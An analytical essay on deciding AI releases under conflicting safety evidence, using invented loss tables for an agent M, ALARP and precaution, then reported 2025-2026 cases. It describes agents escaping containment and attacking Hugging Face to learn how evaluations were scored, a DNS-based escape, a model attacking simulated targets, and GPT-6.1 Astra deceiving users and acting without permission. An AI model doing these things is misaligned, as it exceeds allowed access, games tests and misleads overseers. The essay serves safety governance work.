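The board may have to decide whether to release agent M, the invented example, before anyone has rerun the tests or collected thousands of clean tasks from real use. The evidence bears on how likely M is to overstep too often, but the decision also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be and who would bear the consequences. People can therefore agree about the evidence and still disagree about the release, or the reverse.

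*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the analogy of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been wrong 1 time in 20. When the forecaster predicts sun, a listener can be 95% confident in it, which is enough for planning a picnic but perhaps not for a farmer who would lose a harvest to rain. Similarly, a developer needs more confidence in a safety claim when the system could do more harm. Standards for cars and aircraft software set out how much assurance work each level of risk requires, but developers of frontier AI have to decide this for themselves.

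### A loss table for agent M

The board can release M to everyone, release it only to a few customers who keep backups, with staff checking their tasks, or delay until the developer has finished its tests. As before, H1 is the hypothesis that M meets its limit, and H2 is the hypothesis that it oversteps in about 6% of tasks.

| Option (invented losses) | Loss under H1 | Loss under H2 |
|---|---|---|
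| Full release | 0 | 100 |
| Restricted release | 5 | 20 |
| Delay | 8 | 8 |

The restrictions cost 5 units in supervision and lost sales under either hypothesis. Under H2, damage to the few customers' files adds another 15 units. The loss from delay is 8 units because everyone has to wait.

If *p* is the probability of H2, the expected losses are:

- full release: 100*p*
- restricted release: 5(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 5 + 15*p*
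- delay: 8

Full and restricted release are equally good when 100*p* = 5 + 15*p*, or when *p* is about 5.9%. Restricted release and delay are equally good when 5 + 15*p* = 8, or when *p* is 20%. So the board should release M fully if the probability of H2 is below about 5.9%, restrict the release if it is between 5.9% and 20%, and delay if it is above 20%.

The four probabilities calculated earlier for M lead to all three decisions.

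| Evidence counted (invented example) | Probability of H2 | Full release | Restricted release | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A, suite trusted | 2.2% | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8 | Full release |
| Results A and B, suite trusted | 8.3% | 8.3 | 6.2 | 8 | Restricted release |
| Result A, suite undercut by C | 21.3% | 21.3 | 8.2 | 8 | Delay |
| Results A and B, suite undercut by C | 52% | 52 | 12.8 | 8 | Delay |

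Only a developer who ignored the outside evaluator and dismissed finding C could use these figures to justify a full release.

Suppose two experts read the same record, and one puts H2 at 7% and the other at 18%. Both should still recommend a restricted release. If their estimates were 5% and 7%, the first should recommend a full release and the second a restricted one. That dispute matters less than it seems, because at 5% the two options differ by only 0.75 units. The board can save time by asking each expert whether their estimate is above or below a threshold before asking them to agree on a number.

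The losses deserve as much scrutiny as the probabilities. If a full release under H2 would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the board should restrict the release once H2 is more probable than about 0.5%. This threshold also depends on whose losses the table includes. Suppose the developer counts only what it would have to pay, and its contracts make it liable for a fifth of the damage. Full release under H2 then costs it 20 units and restricted release costs it 8, so full release looks best until the probability of H2 reaches about 29%. The threshold is higher on the same evidence because the developer has left most of its customers' losses out of the table.

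### What another test would be worth

If the probability of H2 is 8.3%, the best option is a restricted release, with an expected loss of 6.2. If a test could first show which hypothesis is true, the board would release M fully under H1 and lose nothing, or delay under H2 and lose 8. The expected loss would then be 0.083 × 8, or about 0.7, so the test would be worth up to about 5.6 units.

That figure has to cover both the delay and the cost of running the test. If each month of waiting loses 2 units, the board should not wait three months even for a conclusive answer. Most tests are less than conclusive. A test that detects H2 nine times in ten and raises a false alarm one time in ten under H1 would be worth about 4.1 units.

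A test has no value for this decision if the board would do the same thing whatever the result. For example, if the probability of H2 is 52%, another run of tests that M can recognise would leave it far above 20% whether or not M passed, and the board would still delay. An experiment on whether recognising a test changes M's behaviour could lower the probability to 8.3% and so change the decision.

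A restricted release can also serve as a test. If M oversteps in 6% of tasks, staff who check every task have about a 95% chance of seeing a violation within the first 50. Fifty clean tasks would reduce the probability that M oversteps at this rate from 8.3% to about 0.4%, which is low enough for a full release. This assumes that the 50 tasks include long ones, that M does not behave better because it notices the checks, and that the only alternative to H1 is a rate of 6%. Fifty clean tasks would be very weak evidence against a rate of 0.3%, which also exceeds the limit.

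Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assessing how critical the decision is, as well as how critical the system is. They ask how much harm a bad decision might do before anyone detects it, and whether people could recover from it. By that measure, restricting M's release is a much less critical decision than releasing it to everyone, although the system is the same.

### Deciding without probabilities

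If nobody can defend a probability for H2, the board may prefer a rule that doesn't use one. Under the worst-case rule, the board chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest possible losses are 100 for full release, 20 for restricted release and 8 for delay, so the board delays.

Under the minimax-regret rule, the board compares each option with the one that would have been best in hindsight. The best option is full release under H1, with a loss of 0, and delay under H2, with a loss of 8.

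| Option (invented example) | Regret under H1 | Regret under H2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Restricted release | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Delay | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Delay again ranks best. Unlike expected loss, both rules give H2 the same influence however improbable it is. If H2 had a probability of one in a million, a board following either rule would still accept a loss of 8 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.0001 units.

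The two rules can lead to different decisions. If better backups reduced the loss from a restricted release under H2 from 20 to 12, the largest regret for that option would fall to 5, and the board would choose it under minimax regret. Under the worst-case rule it would still delay, because 12 is more than 8. Minimax regret is also odd in that removing an option the board would not choose can change its decision. In this version of the example, if the board ruled out full release, the largest regret would become 4 for restricted release and 3 for delay, so the board would switch to delay.

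The worst-case rule requires someone to have thought about the worst outcome of each option. If delay could cause 25 units of harm, perhaps because a hospital needs M, the same rule would lead to a restricted release. So a board that uses the rule should look for the harms of waiting as carefully as for the harms of release.

The experts can often at least agree on a range. If they all place H2 between 7% and 18%, a restricted release is best throughout and the board needs no special rule. If they can narrow it only to between 2% and 30%, the board might still use that range by comparing each option's highest expected loss within it. Those losses are 30 for full release, 9.5 for restricted release and 8 for delay, so delay is best by a small margin.

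### Who has to prove what

These rules don't specify who has the burden of proof. On a precautionary view, a developer that might cause serious harm must show before release that the harm is acceptably unlikely. Safety cases usually start from this position. On an expected-net-benefit view, neither side has the burden, and the board chooses the option with the best balance of gains and losses.

British law has an intermediate standard, which requires those who create a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its test from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a safety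 measure only by showing that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

HSE calls this a bias towards safety and thinks the bias should grow with the risk. It has no formula for when a disproportion is gross, so the people involved have to argue it case by case. A company can't justify leaving out a measure by saying it can't afford it, or assume that a practice is good enough because everyone in the industry follows it. Among the measures whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, the company must take the one that leaves the least risk.

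Suppose that, for agent M, full release is the starting point and a sacrifice is grossly disproportionate if it exceeds three times the benefit. If the probability of H2 is 2.2%, restricting the release means sacrificing 5 units to prevent an expected 1.9 units of damage. The sacrifice is 2.7 times the benefit, so the developer must restrict the release. Delay means sacrificing 8 units to prevent 2.2, or 3.6 times the benefit, so the developer may refuse to delay. If the probability is 8.3%, the same delay prevents 8.3 units of damage, so the developer must delay. The table also includes a precautionary board that releases nothing until the probability of H2 is below 1%.

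| Standard (invented example) | H2 at 2.2% | H2 at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net benefit | Full release | Restricted release |
| ALARP, with a factor of three | Restricted release | Delay |
| Precaution, with a bar of 1% | Delay | Delay |

Treating delay as a safety measure extends HSE's guidance beyond its main purpose. HSE counts the cost of temporary shutdowns, but it wrote the test mainly for making an activity safer, not for deciding whether to begin it.

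The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the British government set up to review nuclear regulation, criticised how people interpret the British standard of "reasonably practicable". It reported that their interpretation encourages risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions, which adds cost and delay. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the taskforce later recommended that ministers direct regulators on how to interpret the standard. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, and Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025) notes that it also issued guidance containing nine principles. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for tolerable risk.

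The critics have identified a real weakness, because without an agreed factor a cautious regulator can always ask for more. But ALARP still seems better than the alternatives for a system like M. A developer that gathers little evidence will find it harder to refuse a safety measure under ALARP, whereas it would gain under net benefit because nobody could then show that H2 is probable.

### When the harm would be catastrophic

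In the example, the worst M can do is destroy files. Suppose a system might cause a catastrophe, which the board enters in its table as a loss of one million units, while the loss from delay is still 8. One expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, so the expected loss from release is 1,000 units by the first estimate and 0.1 by the second. The estimates clearly favor opposite decisions, delay for the first and release for the second, and the board can't feasibly run enough tests to learn which expert is closer.

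Expected net benefit gives no usable answer here, because the decision depends entirely on a number that nobody can check. The same dispute affects ALARP. By the second expert's figure, delay costs 80 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate by most standards. But the developer has to show this, and cannot unless it can defend the figure of 1 in 10 million. HSE notes that the greatest uncertainties generally concern unlikely events with severe consequences. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) adds that possible severity, rather than probability, has often dominated regulation where the risks are very uncertain, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

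A precautionary board would delay too, which is reasonable while better evidence is on its way. But if no evidence could ever satisfy the board, the delay becomes a permanent ban, and the board should defend it as one. A ban can also do serious harm. Barrett and colleagues examined the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international treaty against building superintelligent AI. Carrying on would lead to extinction if the book is right, but if it is wrong, countries that stop may give up medical, scientific and economic benefits and fall behind those that ignore the treaty.

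Barrett and colleagues note that a country could leave such a treaty and resume development, and that a country that declined to sign could sign later. But signing later would not help if the catastrophe came first. This asymmetry favours pausing, unless falling behind would also be irreversible.

For systems without precedent, they recommend decisions that increase understanding, such as gradual deployment. This works if problems start small. But as they summarize the book's argument, a misaligned system hides its aims until people have lost control, so a gradual release would give no usable warning. Much of the dispute about catastrophic risk depends on whether that claim is true.

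Some people object to entering such harms in a loss table because any figure for the end of civilisation is arbitrary, and multiplying it by ten divides the threshold for release by about ten. People also judge very large harms badly. Barrett and colleagues cite research on scope insensitivity, the tendency for concern not to grow in proportion to the size of a harm. A board member may therefore feel much the same about a thousand deaths as about a million.

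Adding up losses also hides how they are distributed. HSE reports that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each. According to *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's inspectors of major hazards therefore consider the risk of many deaths at once as well as the risk to the most exposed individual. Bloomfield and Rushby add that how tolerable a risk is depends on who bears it, who benefits and which technology is involved. People have judged deaths caused by self-driving cars 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers, a difference that a table cannot represent if it assigns the same value to every death.

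If the table leaves out catastrophe, the board still has to choose, and it may treat the risk as zero. It is better to first set a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, like the yearly limit of one in ten million in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, and then use the table only for options that stay below it. That way, the board doesn't have to assign a value to the catastrophe. The developer still has to show that an option stays below the ceiling. This may be impossible with current evidence, but the board would then know that it is refusing for that reason.

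### Who decides and what they record

A company's board can reasonably decide whether to risk losing customers' files, especially if the customers know the risk and can refuse it, but it has a much weaker claim to decide whether to risk harming people who have no say and gain nothing. When HSE assessed nuclear power stations, it considered only what safeguards they should have and left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Where interested parties held opposing views based on deep beliefs, HSE expected ministers or the commission that oversaw it to consult those parties and then make the final decision.

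Whoever decides should leave a record that a later reviewer can check. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to summarise a large case in a sentencing statement, which briefly explains why the system is safe, how confident people can be, and where and how to use it. When the evidence conflicts, the record also needs to state the disagreements and the conditions. For agent M, it might contain the following entries.

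| Entry | Agent M (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted release to ten customers for two months |
| State of the original claim | Unsupported, because result B and finding C remain open |
| Claim the board relies on instead | Backups can restore any file that M deletes for these customers |
| Dissent | One expert put H2 at 7% and another at 18%. The second would recommend delay at anything above 20%. |
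| Accepted doubts | The scoring script occasionally misses a borderline violation. The head of product has accepted this risk. |
| Conditions | Staff check every task and suspend M if they find a violation in the first 50. |
| Power to withdraw | The head of safety can suspend M without asking the board. |

The second and third entries keep the evidence separate from the decision. The board has not established that M oversteps in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and releasing M does not add support for that claim. The decision relies on a narrower claim, which someone can test by deleting files and restoring them. The entry on dissent gives the figure at which the second expert would change their recommendation, so a later reviewer will know when to reopen the question.

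### The Personal Understanding Statement

Someone can sign a complete record without understanding it. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that the people who accept a risk must understand it well enough to take responsibility for it, a requirement he adapts from British nuclear regulation. He worries that AI tools will produce fluent safety documents faster than anyone can absorb them. Psychologists have found that people tend to think they understand a complicated system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A board member who has read a well-written case for M may overestimate their understanding in the same way.

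Bloomfield proposes two documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker states what they understand, so that others can challenge it.

Barrett and colleagues worked out the details in August 2026. The statement is a small safety case about the decision-maker, whose top-level claim is that they understand enough to make this decision. It covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why the organisation faces this decision instead of a different one. A person could understand the first three perfectly and still answer the wrong question. M's board, for instance, might understand everything about releasing M without having asked whether a simpler tool would meet its customers' needs.

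The decision-maker should be able to reason about each of the four, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it would have to be revised. They may rely on someone else's understanding, but they have to mark where they do so and justify their trust.

The statement also includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they grasp the item and whether the decision depends on it.

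| Item (invented entries for a member of M's board) | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How M's neural network works inside | Its role only | No, only M's behaviour matters | Record the gap and take no action |
| How the evaluator built its 100 tasks | Its role only | Yes | Rely on the evaluator, and state why it deserves trust |
| Why M overstepped in six of them | Not at all | Yes | Find out before voting, or do not approve the release |

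Barrett and colleagues tried the method over twelve weeks on RobotCorp, their fictional robotics company. They could not justify deploying the coding agent as first proposed, so they changed the question to whether the company should keep investing in safety controls and evidence. Four team members each wrote the part of the statement about one of the four subjects, although a real decision-maker would have to cover all four.

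In the register's most telling entries, the team member in that role recorded having no understanding of how the team had derived the case's target of 1 in 10,000, or of what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment. The decision depended on both. Without an estimate of the loss from delay, nobody could fill in the last row of a loss table like M's. These entries reflect a real gap in the decision, since the team admits that it never compared the cost of the controls with the expected gain in productivity.

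The team also devised tests of how well the decision-maker understands the case. In one, an expert plants errors in an analysis and the decision-maker must find them. In another, the expert secretly prepares changes, such as halving the number of human overseers, and the decision-maker predicts in writing which claims would weaken. In a third, the decision-maker explains the risks on one page to a production-line worker with no background in safety.

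Nobody took the tests, so the trial does not show whether they distinguish people who understand a case from people who have only read it. Some of the tests might fail to do so, because decision-makers would mark their own answers, and people who overestimate their understanding are poor judges of it. The better evidence for the method is that writing the statements made team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. This evidence comes from a small group assessing its own method, but it fits the psychological finding that Bloomfield cites.

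In a large company, much of a statement may depend on trust in other people. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers, and they leave open how the executive could show that this trust is justified. One of their untried tests at least addresses the problem by asking the decision-maker what they would do if they learned that the technical team had not understood an accepted risk either. Each board member could answer that question about finding C before voting on M.

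## Deployment decisions of 2025 and 2026 made on conflicting evidence

Developers have faced versions of agent M's problem with real models. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI rated models as dangerous without proof that they were. OpenAI also released one model whose test results conflicted, withheld another, and halted training after its agents got out of their test environments.

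### What company frameworks say about unsettled evidence

The large developers publish frameworks that commit them to safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

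Developers often don't know whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since others may get more out of it later. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a worrying score on them does not prove that it has. The final rating is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how robust each test was.

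A holistic judgement avoids the false precision that Graydon and Holloway found in formulas, but outsiders can check it only if they see the reasons for it. OpenAI commits to recording why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. It also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

The rule for doubtful cases works best for doubts about a model's capabilities. It helps less when a developer cannot rule out that its model tends to overstep, as with the hypothetical agent M. OpenAI has risk tiers for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.

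Disputes go first to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, which can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The leaders responsible for the business therefore also make the final decision on whether the evidence is good enough to release the product.

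Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the new version 3 relies on published roadmaps and on risk reports like those that METR reviewed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

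OpenAI has a more limited clause of this kind, under which it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A rival's release is no evidence that a developer's own model is safe. It only makes waiting less attractive, so a developer that uses such a clause should record the release as a reason for its decision and leave it out of the safety argument.

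### Ratings based on what nobody could rule out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires these protections. The model's knowledge of such weapons had improved enough that Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that it had crossed the threshold, as it had for earlier models.

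OpenAI applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web and in other software. In July 2025 it treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The later laboratory trial with novices does not contradict that caution.

Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was assuming new models could pose a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in this area, again as a precaution.

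A developer can justify such a rating without settling the dispute about capability, just as experts with different estimates for agent M could recommend the same release. If using the safeguards means a loss of 1 unit and leaving them off a dangerous model would mean a loss of 200 (both figures are invented), the safeguards are worth having whenever the model has more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

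The decision was comparatively easy in these cases because both companies could still release the model, but they had to defend a different argument. A developer that stops claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability has to replace that inability argument with a control argument about its safeguards. It can leave the evidence about capability unresolved only if the evidence about the safeguards is good.

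Precautionary ratings also make the labels less informative. A reader who sees "High" can't tell whether testers found the ability or only failed to rule it out. The developer should state which, because a later reviewer who finds the ability in the next model will want to know whether it is new.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed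 aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

If a safety case had claimed that agents under test cannot affect outside systems, the incident would be a rebutting defeater for that claim, and no number of earlier tests without an escape would outweigh it. The incident would also undercut any calculation that treated the agents as independent, because agents that exchange files can spread a successful exploit. It is also a reason to doubt the evaluation's scores, since agents that learn how a test is scored may do well without having the ability it measures.

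OpenAI responded by stopping work, then gathering evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for workloads that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations produced "more evidence of alignment".

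During this work, OpenAI also determined on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls. The determination followed the same "cannot rule out" reasoning as the earlier ratings, but it disrupted work much more because a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

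The pauses resemble Assurance 2.0's strict rule about unresolved doubts, but the condition for ending them, "more evidence of alignment", was much vaguer because it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the largest run on 28 August, which was ten days after it announced the hold. A reviewer would want to know which result ended the hold, and whether OpenAI had decided beforehand that this result would be sufficient.

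Part of the repair was a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

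Anyone who relied on this system in a safety case would have to argue that an agent cannot do serious damage in about an hour, which is hard to support after the Hugging Face incident. They would also need evidence of how often the classifiers miss something, because the time limits start only after a detection.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. Selected organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

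The evidence about Astra's behaviour was mixed. One result came from an internal OpenAI test and the other from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The Next Web reported AISI's figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned outcomes on one internal OpenAI test | 18.8% | 3.4% |
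| Runs in which the model attacked simulated targets outside its task, in AISI's test | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better than its predecessor by a factor of 5.5 on the first test and worse by a factor of 4.6 on the second, and both results can be true. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and the attacks took place entirely in simulation. The 29.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user of the public version will see such behaviour. It is more relevant to the testers with full access and to what would happen if the safeguards failed.

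AISI's figures are unlikely to be due to chance, though that depends on the number of runs. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 3 attacks by Sol and 14 by Astra. If those 17 attacks had been spread at random across the 96 runs, Sol would have had 3 or fewer about once in 320 times. With more runs and the same percentages, a chance result would be even less likely.

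The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% in the first row of the table can't establish that Astra was the safer model without an estimate of how harmful each kind of failure is. Suppose that a share *q* of all tasks resembled AISI's and the rest resembled OpenAI's, with the same safeguards as in each test. Under the mixture formula used earlier for agent M, Astra would produce fewer bad outcomes overall as long as *q* was below about 40%. But an attack on an outside system may do far more damage than a typical failure on the internal test. If it were 100 times as harmful, Astra would do more total harm once *q* exceeded about 0.7%, or 1 task in 150.

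Astra's reasoning had also become harder to monitor. Like finding C for agent M, this isn't a violation, but it weakens any evidence that depends on reading the model's reasoning. If OpenAI's graders used that reasoning to identify misaligned outcomes, some of the improvement could come from failures they no longer noticed. If they judged only the model's actions, the figure would still be valid, but monitoring after release would be in doubt.

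AISI's result became public on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. OpenAI might have known the result before it decided, because AISI had tested a pre-release version, but the dates do not establish that. If OpenAI did know, its reasons for release should include a response to the result, for instance that the classifiers and refusals made up for the model's behaviour. If it did not, it released a model it had rated Critical before the result of a relevant government test was available. That would be a fault in timing rather than in how OpenAI weighed the evidence, and a fixed order for testing and release decisions could prevent it.

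### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and chose not to release it. Mowshowitz quotes a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

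The second fault is close to agent M's and resembles what AISI saw in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released. The difference in outcome could be reasonable, since a model may overstep in everyday work without attacking anything, and ordinary users would then meet the problem every day. But Jain's account, as the Journal reported it, compares the new model with the old one and not with a fixed limit. A reviewer can learn from this that the product got worse, but not how much overstepping OpenAI would accept or whether GPT-6 Astra itself was within the limit.

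OpenAI's explanations also differ in emphasis. The Journal described safety concerns that researchers had raised during testing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented the decision on television as a normal business decision, made because the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, but they set different precedents, because withholding a model that customers would dislike does not commit a company to withholding an unsafe model that they would like.

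OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model. That makes sense if the later stage of training caused the deception and overstepping, as its plan implies. A safety case for the next model would have to state and support this claim about the cause, or the doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra would carry over.

### A second escape and the turn to safety cases

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the domain name system, which translates web addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November post, says that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The incident did far less damage than the one in July, but it was more worrying in one way because OpenAI had spent August tightening its containment, so the escape was evidence against the repaired system as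 well as the original one.

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it could not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment) alone. By November it described four layers of protection: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Training environments for frontier models would no longer connect to the live internet. OpenAI had also built a control room that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own shutdown mechanism.

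The 35-second figure is good evidence of how fast staff can stop a model once they have decided to, but it does not cover the time needed to notice the problem. The value of having four layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If a model's reasoning is hard to monitor, the monitoring layer is weaker and the alignment layer is harder to check.

Between the escape and the November post, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the part most relevant to conflicting evidence, a compulsory dissent. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently, and reports on both. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior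 leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

If a new problem such as a security flaw might invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect immediately. A run also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Staff must store transcripts of agents' activity where no one can alter them. The leaders responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

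This is close to what assurance researchers recommend, with a counter-case, an answer to it and conditions for reopening. The vetoes matter most, because under these guidelines one unpersuaded reviewer can stop a training run, whereas under the *Preparedness Framework* leaders who disagree about a release can still end up approving it. But the guidelines cover only training, and no published rule gives the head of safety the same veto over a release, although a release exposes many more people to the model.

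Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about the habit of listing risks one by one, which is the completeness problem Rushby raised. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible because blocked attempts are evidence about the model, and a record of completed harm also depends on how well the safeguards worked.

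In November, OpenAI brought in outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo's work comes closest to reviewing a safety case. As Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims:

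- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An assessor could find the first three claims well supported and still reject the case because of the fourth. If subversive reasoning would not be detectable, finding none in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there was none.

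OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions, but it cannot publish what it learns in discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic, which had promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

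Others doubt that safety cases should decide the pace of AI development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Companies and auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to continue, and would approve dangerous models. He adds that blocking deployment may come too late and would not prevent theft of the research behind a model.

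His argument fits the decision on Astra better than the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI released Astra with conflicting evidence on record, but it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at some commercial cost and without a regulator forcing it to. Two decisions are too few to show which is typical. In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would give priority to monitorability, which was one of Astra's weak points. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, and said that common standards would spare careful developers that disadvantage. Such standards would reduce the pressure Westover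 describes but would not supply the missing theory.

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches and was lead writer of the one on Astra. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He argued that specific rules would not be enough without a change in culture. He wanted laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not lead to disaster.

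His most specific complaint was that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. Feakins and colleagues had made a similar complaint from outside, about published papers. Robinson's testimony is stronger because he worked where such colleagues would have been most useful. He also asked for new science to establish that more capable models will behave safely when nobody is watching, and said in an interview that alignment is a scientific problem, not an engineering one, because nobody knows how to solve it.

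Experienced safety engineers could improve planning, redundancy and incident handling fairly soon, but they could not supply the knowledge about behaviour that Robinson says does not exist. A laboratory that met only the first of his two requests would run its containment better but still could not assess the model's motives.

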